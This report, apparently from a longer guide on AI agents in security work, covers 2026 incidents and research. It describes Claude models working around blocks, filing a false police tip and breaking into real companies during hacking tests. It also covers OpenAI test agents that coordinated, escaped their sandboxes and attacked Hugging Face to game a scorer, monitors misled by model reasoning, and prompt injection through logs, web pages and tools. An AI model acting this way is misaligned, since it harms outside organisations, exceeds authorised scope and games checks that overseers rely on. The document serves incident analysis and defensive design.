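Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The statistics project is probably the most worrying example for an ordinary employer because it was normal research. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than those in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where Claude models that were supposed to attack simulated targets got into real systems.

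The police tip is an exception to the pattern, because nothing was blocking the model. Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but the police could not have known that. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submission.

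The tip did not harm the investigation because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and took at least nine more days to inform the police. The police told CBS News that Anthropic had notified them on 7 October (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

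Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts of its models' work. The review began in July with tests of hacking ability, where internet access should have been off. It later expanded to other runs in which Claude could reach the internet, and was still under way in October. Anthropic says that the cases so far had minimal real-world impact and that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

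Anthropic has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Some public evaluations now run offline or not at all. The company is also changing its training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report in tests. The tools needed to pass this test, but it was not a hard one because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

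Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often Claude does this.

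### Where are the cases involving security agents?

Detailed public cases of a security agent locking out staff or isolating healthy machines are hard to find, and none is as well documented as the PocketOS deletion. One reason is that many security agents, including most of those Microsoft has released, still can't lock users out or isolate machines.

Where agents do have that power, their mistakes could easily stay private. If an agent wrongly disables an employee's account, the help desk restores it and somebody closes the ticket as a false alarm. Customers may never notice, and the company usually has no duty to tell anyone. It also has a good reason to keep quiet, because explaining what triggered the lockout would help intruders avoid detection. The vendor is unlikely to disclose the mistake either.

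The company may not realise its agent was at fault. An isolated laptop looks much like one with a network problem. Anthropic found the false tip only by going back through old transcripts, and most companies probably don't search their agents' logs for actions that nobody complained about.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that security agents are safe. Even the most careful model in Barnes's simulated company took wrong containment actions in nearly half of its runs, and similar mistakes have probably happened in real companies.

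### A trusted security tool that failed at scale

Security software could do great damage before anyone added a language model to it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, the program that monitors each machine for attacks. A new detection rule needed 21 pieces of input, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the last one, it accessed memory it should not have. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

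Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company's checking software had passed the file, and CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at about the same time instead of trying it on a small group first.

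No agent incident has come close to the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. PocketOS lost one database because that was what the token and the request reached. CrowdStrike could crash millions of machines because its customers had all installed the same privileged program and let the company update it automatically. A security agent that a vendor runs for thousands of customers could have a similar reach. If the vendor changed the model or instructions for everyone at once, and the change made the agent mistake a common program for malware, the error would appear everywhere on the same day. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. In 2010, a McAfee antivirus update identified an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled large numbers of computers.

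Agents do add a new kind of risk, though. When the agent at PocketOS met an obstacle, it looked for a password, which CrowdStrike's faulty file couldn't have done. The file also failed the same way on every machine, and engineers could reproduce the fault and fix it. Repeating the agent's job might not produce the same deletion, which makes the fault harder to find in testing.

### Sorting the causes

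The causes overlap, and most of the incidents needed more than one. A security agent could fail in similar ways:

| Cause | Where it occurred | How a security agent could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Replit, Kiro, PocketOS | An agent that only needs to end sessions holds an administrator's credential and deletes an account |
| Wrong target | PocketOS | An agent isolates the computer that has a suspicious internal address now, although another computer had it during the attack |
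| Instruction ignored or incomplete | Replit, PocketOS, the police tip | Told not to disable executives' accounts, an agent resets their passwords instead |
| Workaround of a block | PocketOS, the university server, the state database | Refused access to a log store, an agent uses a password it finds in another log |
| No usable backup | PocketOS, until Railway recovered the data | An agent deletes a suspicious mailbox rule without saving a copy, and the rule turns out to be legitimate |

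Excess access is the most common cause among the destructive cases, and usually the easiest to fix in advance. If the PocketOS agent's token had only allowed it to manage domains, the database would have been safe even if the agent had misjudged everything else. Excess access explains less about Claude's workarounds, because nobody had given the models the state agency's token or a way into the university's server. The models found these themselves, so a list of their initial permissions would have understated what they could do. This matters a lot in a SOC, where logs and seized files often contain working passwords.

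Better instructions would have helped in some cases. Anthropic, for example, could have prohibited form submissions. But a team can't list every harmful action beforehand, and Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite a clear instruction not to change anything.

Backups limit the damage from deletions if they are stored somewhere the agent can't reach. They don't help when an agent makes a false statement to the police or reads data it had no right to read. They also do little for many of the mistakes a security agent is likely to make. If the agent isolates a hospital's patient record server, every record may still be intact, but doctors can't open them until somebody reconnects the server.

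## Why did agents in hacking tests attack real organisations?

In 2026, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real organisations while being tested on hacking. Their task was to break into a practice target, but neither the instructions nor the surrounding systems reliably confined them to it. When the practice target disappeared or the task turned out to be impossible, many of the agents looked elsewhere.

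A hacking test is much like an automated penetration test. In both, somebody gives an agent hacking tools, a target and a goal, then leaves it to run for hours. The agent scans networks, tries passwords and runs commands on a server. Doing this without the owner's consent is a crime in most countries, so the test is legitimate only if the agent stays within its scope, meaning the systems it has permission to attack. An agent often can't tell whether a computer is in scope by looking at it, because people who build exercises try to make them realistic, and a practice company's login page looks much like a real one.

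AI companies also run these tests without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they want to measure what a model can do. A security team with vetted access to a less restricted model works under similar conditions.

### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic started checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

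That review missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. The search also found the four known incidents, which suggests it would have caught similar ones.

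All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access when some of the machines were online. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the flag, the hidden text it had to retrieve.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
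|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Copied user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | It lost access to the company's system |
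| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that required publishing software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

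The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. The research model spent a long time testing its internet connection and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet.

Mythos 5 came closest to the right answer. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

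The early version of Opus 4.6 is easier to excuse because it tried to stop eight times, starting as soon as it found that its target was gone. A working stop command would probably have prevented the whole incident.

### From a faulty set-up to faulty judgement

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It argued that the models had reason to think everything they encountered was simulated, because they had been told in the prompt that they were offline. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its most recent, had stopped without being told to.

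Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. But the false statement doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company that it knew was real. It also can't explain a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

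In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and named two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could hurt somebody. Anthropic also accepted that it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based mainly on what they had written.

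To test for biased reasoning, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real after 1% of its actions and described it as part of a simulation after 72%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was busy with its task. But that difference would explain the original not mentioning whether the evidence was real, which happened after 27% of its actions, better than it would explain wrong answers. The gap was smaller for the research model, whose copies judged 66% of the results real, while the original had clearly called the evidence real after 31% of its actions.

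The researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, the figure had fallen close to zero, although the model had seen far more evidence. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%).

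None of this shows whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of doubts it had not written down, but the tools for this can give false readings. The question matters because clearer information would correct an honest mistake but might do little for a model that is looking for excuses.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

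Anthropic investigated this with resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off just before an important decision, edited what the model had seen, then had the model continue from there many times and counted how often it took the harmful step. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package plan | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
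| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never used its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It engaged the company in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
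| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Allowed it to end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

Mythos 5 could acknowledge that the target was probably real and still go ahead, so a lack of information was not its only problem. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target seemed real. A penetration tester would want this, but the model almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

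Resampling also weakened the encouraging result from July. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in the others. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

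A reminder to stay in scope became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. Researchers inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn of its own work, and in 40% after three. Real penetration tests can run for hundreds of turns, so an agent may no longer be following a scope it read at the start.

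In these experiments, the model continued an existing run, often one in which it had already misbehaved. Another model sometimes simulated the outside systems, and AI graders judged most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic also built new exercises to see how its models behave from the start of a run. In the one closest to the real incidents, an AI auditor simulated the internet, and the only way to get the flag was outside the stated scope. In 82% of its runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of their runs.

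That is a big improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every older model. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, even though it had attacked a real company in four separate runs, so a fairly low rate in this exercise doesn't mean a model is safe.

The simulation is also weak evidence of how often these models would attack real targets. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least some of its surroundings were fake. A model that attacks only companies it has correctly identified as fake would get the same score as one that also attacks real companies. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary exercise. However, a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would lower the rates.

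Some agents also acted recklessly in tests that didn't involve hacking. In simulated software and data engineering jobs that no agent could finish without crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic hasn't found a single cause, but leaving tasks that teach limits out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed. The company trained two versions of the model. One version's training included a few early examples of these tasks, such as one with a legitimate obstacle where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The other version's training left them out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, the released model averaged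 about 4.1 for biased reasoning, while an experimental version with more of this training averaged 2.8.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face was tracing through its logs in July was a large group of OpenAI's test agents. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, because not every flaw can be exploited.

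OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used the service to leave messages for one another, and they got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI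 sells, accounted for roughly 5%.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They also broke into a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used someone else's account at a storage service. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Other agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

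The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the test's documentation and feared that the scorer would reject flags they hadn't captured in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were captured, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face.

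Some agents knew that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent replied "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anthropic's original explanation, that agents falsely believed they were in a simulation, can't account for those that recognised the target as an unrelated outside service.

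OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round an obstacle instead of solving the task, and such attempts became more common as training went on. The impossible tasks then gave them a reason to keep trying, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 left unsolved.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the explanation about training. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits, to test whether models were willing to carry it out. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

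The outside investigation also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say their report mentions every important omission. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident from the investigation.

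### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
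| 4–5 July | The shared software service failed, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 19 July. The Decoder reports that the company had announced the intrusion three days earlier and had already contacted the FBI.

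OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June and staff found the right test, but the decision that followed was wrong. The people who had seen the message board and the people who could stop the tests understood the situation differently, and the test kept running while nobody fully understood it. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for not reflecting enough on the company's decisions and safety culture. OpenAI does admit in the report that earlier signals could have triggered a response, and says it is reviewing those decisions separately.

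OpenAI has since stopped all training and use of the research model and restricted access to its stored copies. It removed the shared software service from the affected environment, cut back network access and put high-risk code in stronger sandboxes. It now uses AI monitors to examine agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

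OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and the next one may look different. The new rule about pausing may be more valuable, because it would also cover behaviour that staff don't yet understand.

### Lessons for a penetration-testing agent

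A team that builds a penetration-testing agent should tell it the truth about its surroundings. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. A false claim gives the agent a reason to doubt everything else it sees, but an instruction still applies even if the environment is not what the team expected. Being truthful is easier in a real penetration test than in an exercise, because the team can say that every system is real and that most belong to people who have not agreed to be tested.

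The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic asks its testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution. A penetration-testing team can't do that, because the customer wants to find out whether there is a way in. A well-defended system therefore gives the agent an impossible task, and impossible tasks drove much of the behaviour at both companies. The instructions should treat "no weakness found" as a complete result, and the team should test that the stop command works before the agent needs it. The team should also limit the agent's effort, because agents at OpenAI that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

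Scope reminders stop working within a few turns, so something outside the model has to enforce the scope, for example by blocking connections to addresses that aren't on the list of permitted targets. The list should give exact addresses as well as company names. Opus 4.7 assumed a real company was in scope because the company's website was reachable from the exercise network and its name was almost the same as the fictional target's.

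Sharing work between agents is useful but creates another risk. CAI's swarms and Cloudflare's database let one agent build on another's work, but at OpenAI the same kind of sharing spread stolen credentials and bad goals. An agent shouldn't treat a message from another agent as permission. Teams should also check which services their agents share, including any not meant for communication.

Reviewers should look at what the agent did before they read its reasoning. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that checks transcripts after a run. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. Reviewers still need the reasoning, though, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not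 written about the harm it caused.

### What changes for a defensive agent

An agent that triages alerts or contains intruders is much less likely to attack another organisation, because nobody has told it to break into anything and it usually runs with its provider's safeguards switched on. In OpenAI's early experiments, running the model with the instructions and harness of a commercial product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

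Anthropic's filters for hacking requests would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But they reacted within the first few thousand words, before the model had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would presumably block an authorised penetration test too, so penetration testers can't rely on them for protection. A team that gets permission to relax the filters has to set its own limits instead.

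The advice about failure does apply to defensive agents. Judging an alert is impossible when its logs are missing, and an agent that has to reach a verdict may look for another way to get the evidence. The state agency's database in the previous section is a mild example from ordinary research, with no hacking involved. Letting a triage agent answer "uncertain" takes some of an analyst's time, but it gives the agent much less reason to improvise.

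A defensive agent would normally have no reason to think its surroundings are simulated, except during a drill. If a team tells its agent that today's alerts are part of an exercise and a real intruder arrives that afternoon, the agent may dismiss the intruder as part of the exercise, just as Mythos 5 dismissed the security scanners as part of a simulation.

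## How can attackers mislead a security agent through the data it reads?

Attackers can mislead a security agent with prompt injection, which means placing text in the data it reads to make the agent follow their instructions. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such text made models call real attacks harmless, blame the wrong computer and choose commands that would have helped the attacker.

The weakness comes from the agent loop, which mixes the team's instructions with the results of tool calls. The model can't reliably distinguish the sentences it should follow from those it shouldn't. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

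### Evidence that the attacker writes

A security agent reads hostile text all the time, because the attacker under investigation wrote much of the evidence, such as the phishing email and the text inside the malware sample. Similarly, when a penetration-testing agent examines a server, the server's owner controls every reply. An office chatbot encounters hostile text only if somebody has planted it in a document or web page that the user later opens.

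Attackers can also plant misleading text in ordinary logs. The record of a web request includes the address the visitor asked for and a description of the visitor's browser, both supplied by the visitor's computer. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers need no extra effort to deliver the text. The defender logs every attempt to break into a website, so the same request can carry both the attack and a harmless explanation for it.

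Cloud logs also record file names chosen by outsiders, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026). Decoys, fake systems that attract intruders, increase this exposure. If a decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can write anything there and expect a defender to read it.

Other fields are much safer. The defender's own systems normally supply the time of an event, the account's internal number and whether a sign-in succeeded. An attacker can change the source address by connecting from another computer, but can't write a sentence in it.

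### From a failed sign-in to a closed alert

Suppose an intruder has stolen the finance employee's password and second factor. Before using them, he tries to sign in with a sentence in place of the account name. The sentence poses as a note from the IT department and says that the foreign address belongs to the company's travel service. In simplified form, the log now contains:

```
Time     Address    Account name entered              Result
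02:09    foreign    [text posing as a note from IT]   failed
02:14    foreign    finance employee                  succeeded
```

The successful sign-in starts the sign-in agent. One of its searches, for other accounts that the foreign address has tried, returns the 02:09 line, which the harness adds to the model's text. The log is accurate, since somebody did enter that text, but if the model accepts the note as true, the address looks approved. The agent then closes the alert without finding the new mailbox rule, and the intruder keeps receiving the company's invoices.

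An attacker can mislead a model by putting instructions in the name and domain fields of a failed sign-in, which the model later reads in the log. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, describes a test in which Windows logged 120 characters in each field, though some identity systems would reject a name that long. When LevelBlue put instructions in those fields and had a model summarise the event, the summary gave a false source address and attributed the failure to a payroll computer. The original records stayed correct, and an analyst who opened them would have seen the planted text. LevelBlue showed one example for each of three kinds of log and didn't name the models, so its results don't indicate how often the attack works.

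### Turning CAI against its users

In 2025 a user, Per Mannermaa Rynning, reported that a malicious server could take over agents built with CAI, the open framework from Alias Robotics. To test this, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set up a web page with a disguised command and text saying the page had a vulnerability. The agent fetched the page, decoded the command and prepared to run it, all in less than 20 seconds. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, but the researchers intercepted it before it ran. Another page made the agent send back its settings, including the key to a paid service.

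The researchers tried 14 variants ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, which means only that every variant worked at least once. A penetration-testing agent is unusually easy to mislead because its job is to find suspicious commands and try them. Defenders can exploit this too. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes misleading an attacker's agent by planting text in the greeting that a server sends to anyone who scans it.

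Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added defences that let CAI run its commands in a container, search web replies for known attack patterns, refuse to write certain scripts and check commands before running them. They repeated the same 14 attack variants, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. This is little evidence of how the filters would handle an attack their designers hadn't seen. The researchers call the protection fragile.

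### Tests on logs and alerts

Pandey and Bhujang tested how planted text affects a model during triage. They generated artificial logs and added misleading text to the 120 malicious ones in each test. The model, GPT-4o mini, had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority worked best for getting an attack labelled harmless. For summaries, the most effective method was to imitate the end of the log and then add a fake verdict.

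| Defence | Attacks labelled harmless after a false claim of authority | Summaries misled by a fake ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Labels marking the fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Labels and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% |

No defence was best in both columns. Summaries are probably more vulnerable because a model can mislead the reader just by leaving the attack out. Almost none of the misled summaries used a "benign" label, so software that searched for that word would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst might miss them too, since people in Bono's phishing trial often trusted a wrong "harmless" verdict.

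GPT-4o mini is much weaker than current models, and it had no tools in this test. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight stronger models that could ask to run commands, which the test harness recorded without running. Shah planted 32 attacks, many disguised as official repair steps, in cloud logs, error reports and similar records, then had each model investigate a fault. Llama 3.3 70B requested the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

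The planted text apparently did affect Sonnet, which requested a dangerous command other than the planted one in 19.4% of the trials with planted text but in none of the trials with harmless logs. Opus requested a dangerous command of any kind, including the planted one, in 15.6% of the trials with planted text and 18% of those with harmless logs, so it seems to have a tendency to do too much even without an attacker.

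Shah also told the models to report their findings and not to carry out fixes. Llama still requested the planted command in 30% of trials, but the rate for every other model fell below 2%. This one-sentence instruction helped a lot, but a team that wants only an investigation can get a firmer guarantee by removing the agent's tools for making changes.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a more recent attack on a common commercial setup, which Tenet Security demonstrated in August 2026. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and records word for word. When an engineer later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the planted text and changes the company's DNS records, which sends the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. The agent then reports the problem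 as solved. The attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code.

The contrast with Sonnet's 0% may partly come from the test methods. Shah ran a fixed set of attacks on every model, whereas Tenet could refine one attack until it succeeded, as a real attacker would. Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable is harder to accept, because it seems to rest on how many of those companies use the affected products. A company is exposed to the DNS attack only if its agent can both read the firewall's log and change the company's DNS records.

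### Why safeguards made for chatbots fit badly

Many safeguards for language models assume that a person is supervising, that the exchange is short, that the input comes from a trusted source and that the output is only text. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, a September 2026 survey by T Y and Nath, explains that penetration-testing agents break all four assumptions. They may run for hours without supervision, and text they read early can influence a command much later. Their input comes from the system they are attacking, and their output runs on real machines.

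Filters that look for dangerous content are also poorly suited to this agent, because its normal work includes running attack commands. A permitted command and a forbidden one may differ only in the target's address, so a filter needs the list of systems in scope to tell them apart.

T Y and Nath judged 15 of 20 penetration-testing frameworks to be highly exposed to attacks through the text an agent receives while running, and the other five to be moderately exposed. They based these ratings on published designs, not on attacks against the software. CAI got the worst rating in all six categories, partly because it supports so many models and outside tools, so a framework can get a worse rating for being flexible even if nobody has exploited that flexibility.

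### Poisoned memory and messages between agents

Planted text can stay in an agent's memory after the alert that contained it is gone. Suppose the sign-in agent saves a note that the foreign address belongs to the travel service. In later runs, the agent will treat the note as fact, and it may never again see the log line that would expose it. T Y and Nath cite an attack called MINJA that plants false memories by sending the agent queries, without direct access to its memory.

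Restricting who may give an agent feedback, as Microsoft does, would not prevent this if the agent could write its own notes from logs. A team could record each note's source, give the note an expiry date and refuse to save any claim that rests only on text an outsider could have written. Summaries passed between tasks, as in GitHub's taskflows, need the same care because they can repeat an attacker's claim without its source.

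Messages between agents can also hide where information came from. Tenet also attacked Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry's AI read a fake error report and repeated the attacker's "fix" as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted that conclusion and ran the malicious code. A second agent that checks the first one's work offers little protection if it reads the same planted text.

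Teams can monitor these messages, but the monitors make many mistakes. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested monitors on 500 artificial attack messages and 500 harmless ones. Their best model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.86, compared with 0.38 for fixed rules. It wrongly flagged 11% of harmless messages and, judging by its scores, caught about 84% of attacks. If a group of agents sent as many messages as OpenAI's, with 70,000 harmless ones, that 11% would mean about 7,700 false alarms. The monitor also read messages as they passed, so it could not stop one before another agent received it.

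### Third-party tools and skills

An agent can also pick up hostile instructions from its own tools. In tool poisoning, a malicious MCP server hides instructions in its tool descriptions. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. In a "rug pull", the customer approves a harmless tool and the supplier later replaces it with a malicious version.

Skills carry similar risks. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent. If a security team installs a skill for analysing malware, its author could influence every investigation that uses it.

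AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, looks for such problems. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, divide its checks into four layers:

| Layer | What the scanner checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Known flaws and exposed services in more than 75 AI software components | Over 1,400 fixed rules |
| Tools | MCP servers and skill packages | A model reads the code, or calls a live server's tools |
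| Agent behaviour | Whether a running agent leaks secrets, misuses tools, obeys text hidden in documents or exceeds a user's access | A model holds adversarial conversations with the agent |
| Model | Whether the model will produce content it should refuse | Attack techniques applied to about 7,200 harmful prompts |

The behaviour check includes a safe test for prompt injection. The scanner hides a request for a harmless marker word in a document, then checks whether the word appears in the agent's reply. But it delivers the document through the chat, so a security team should repeat the test with the request hidden in its real log fields.

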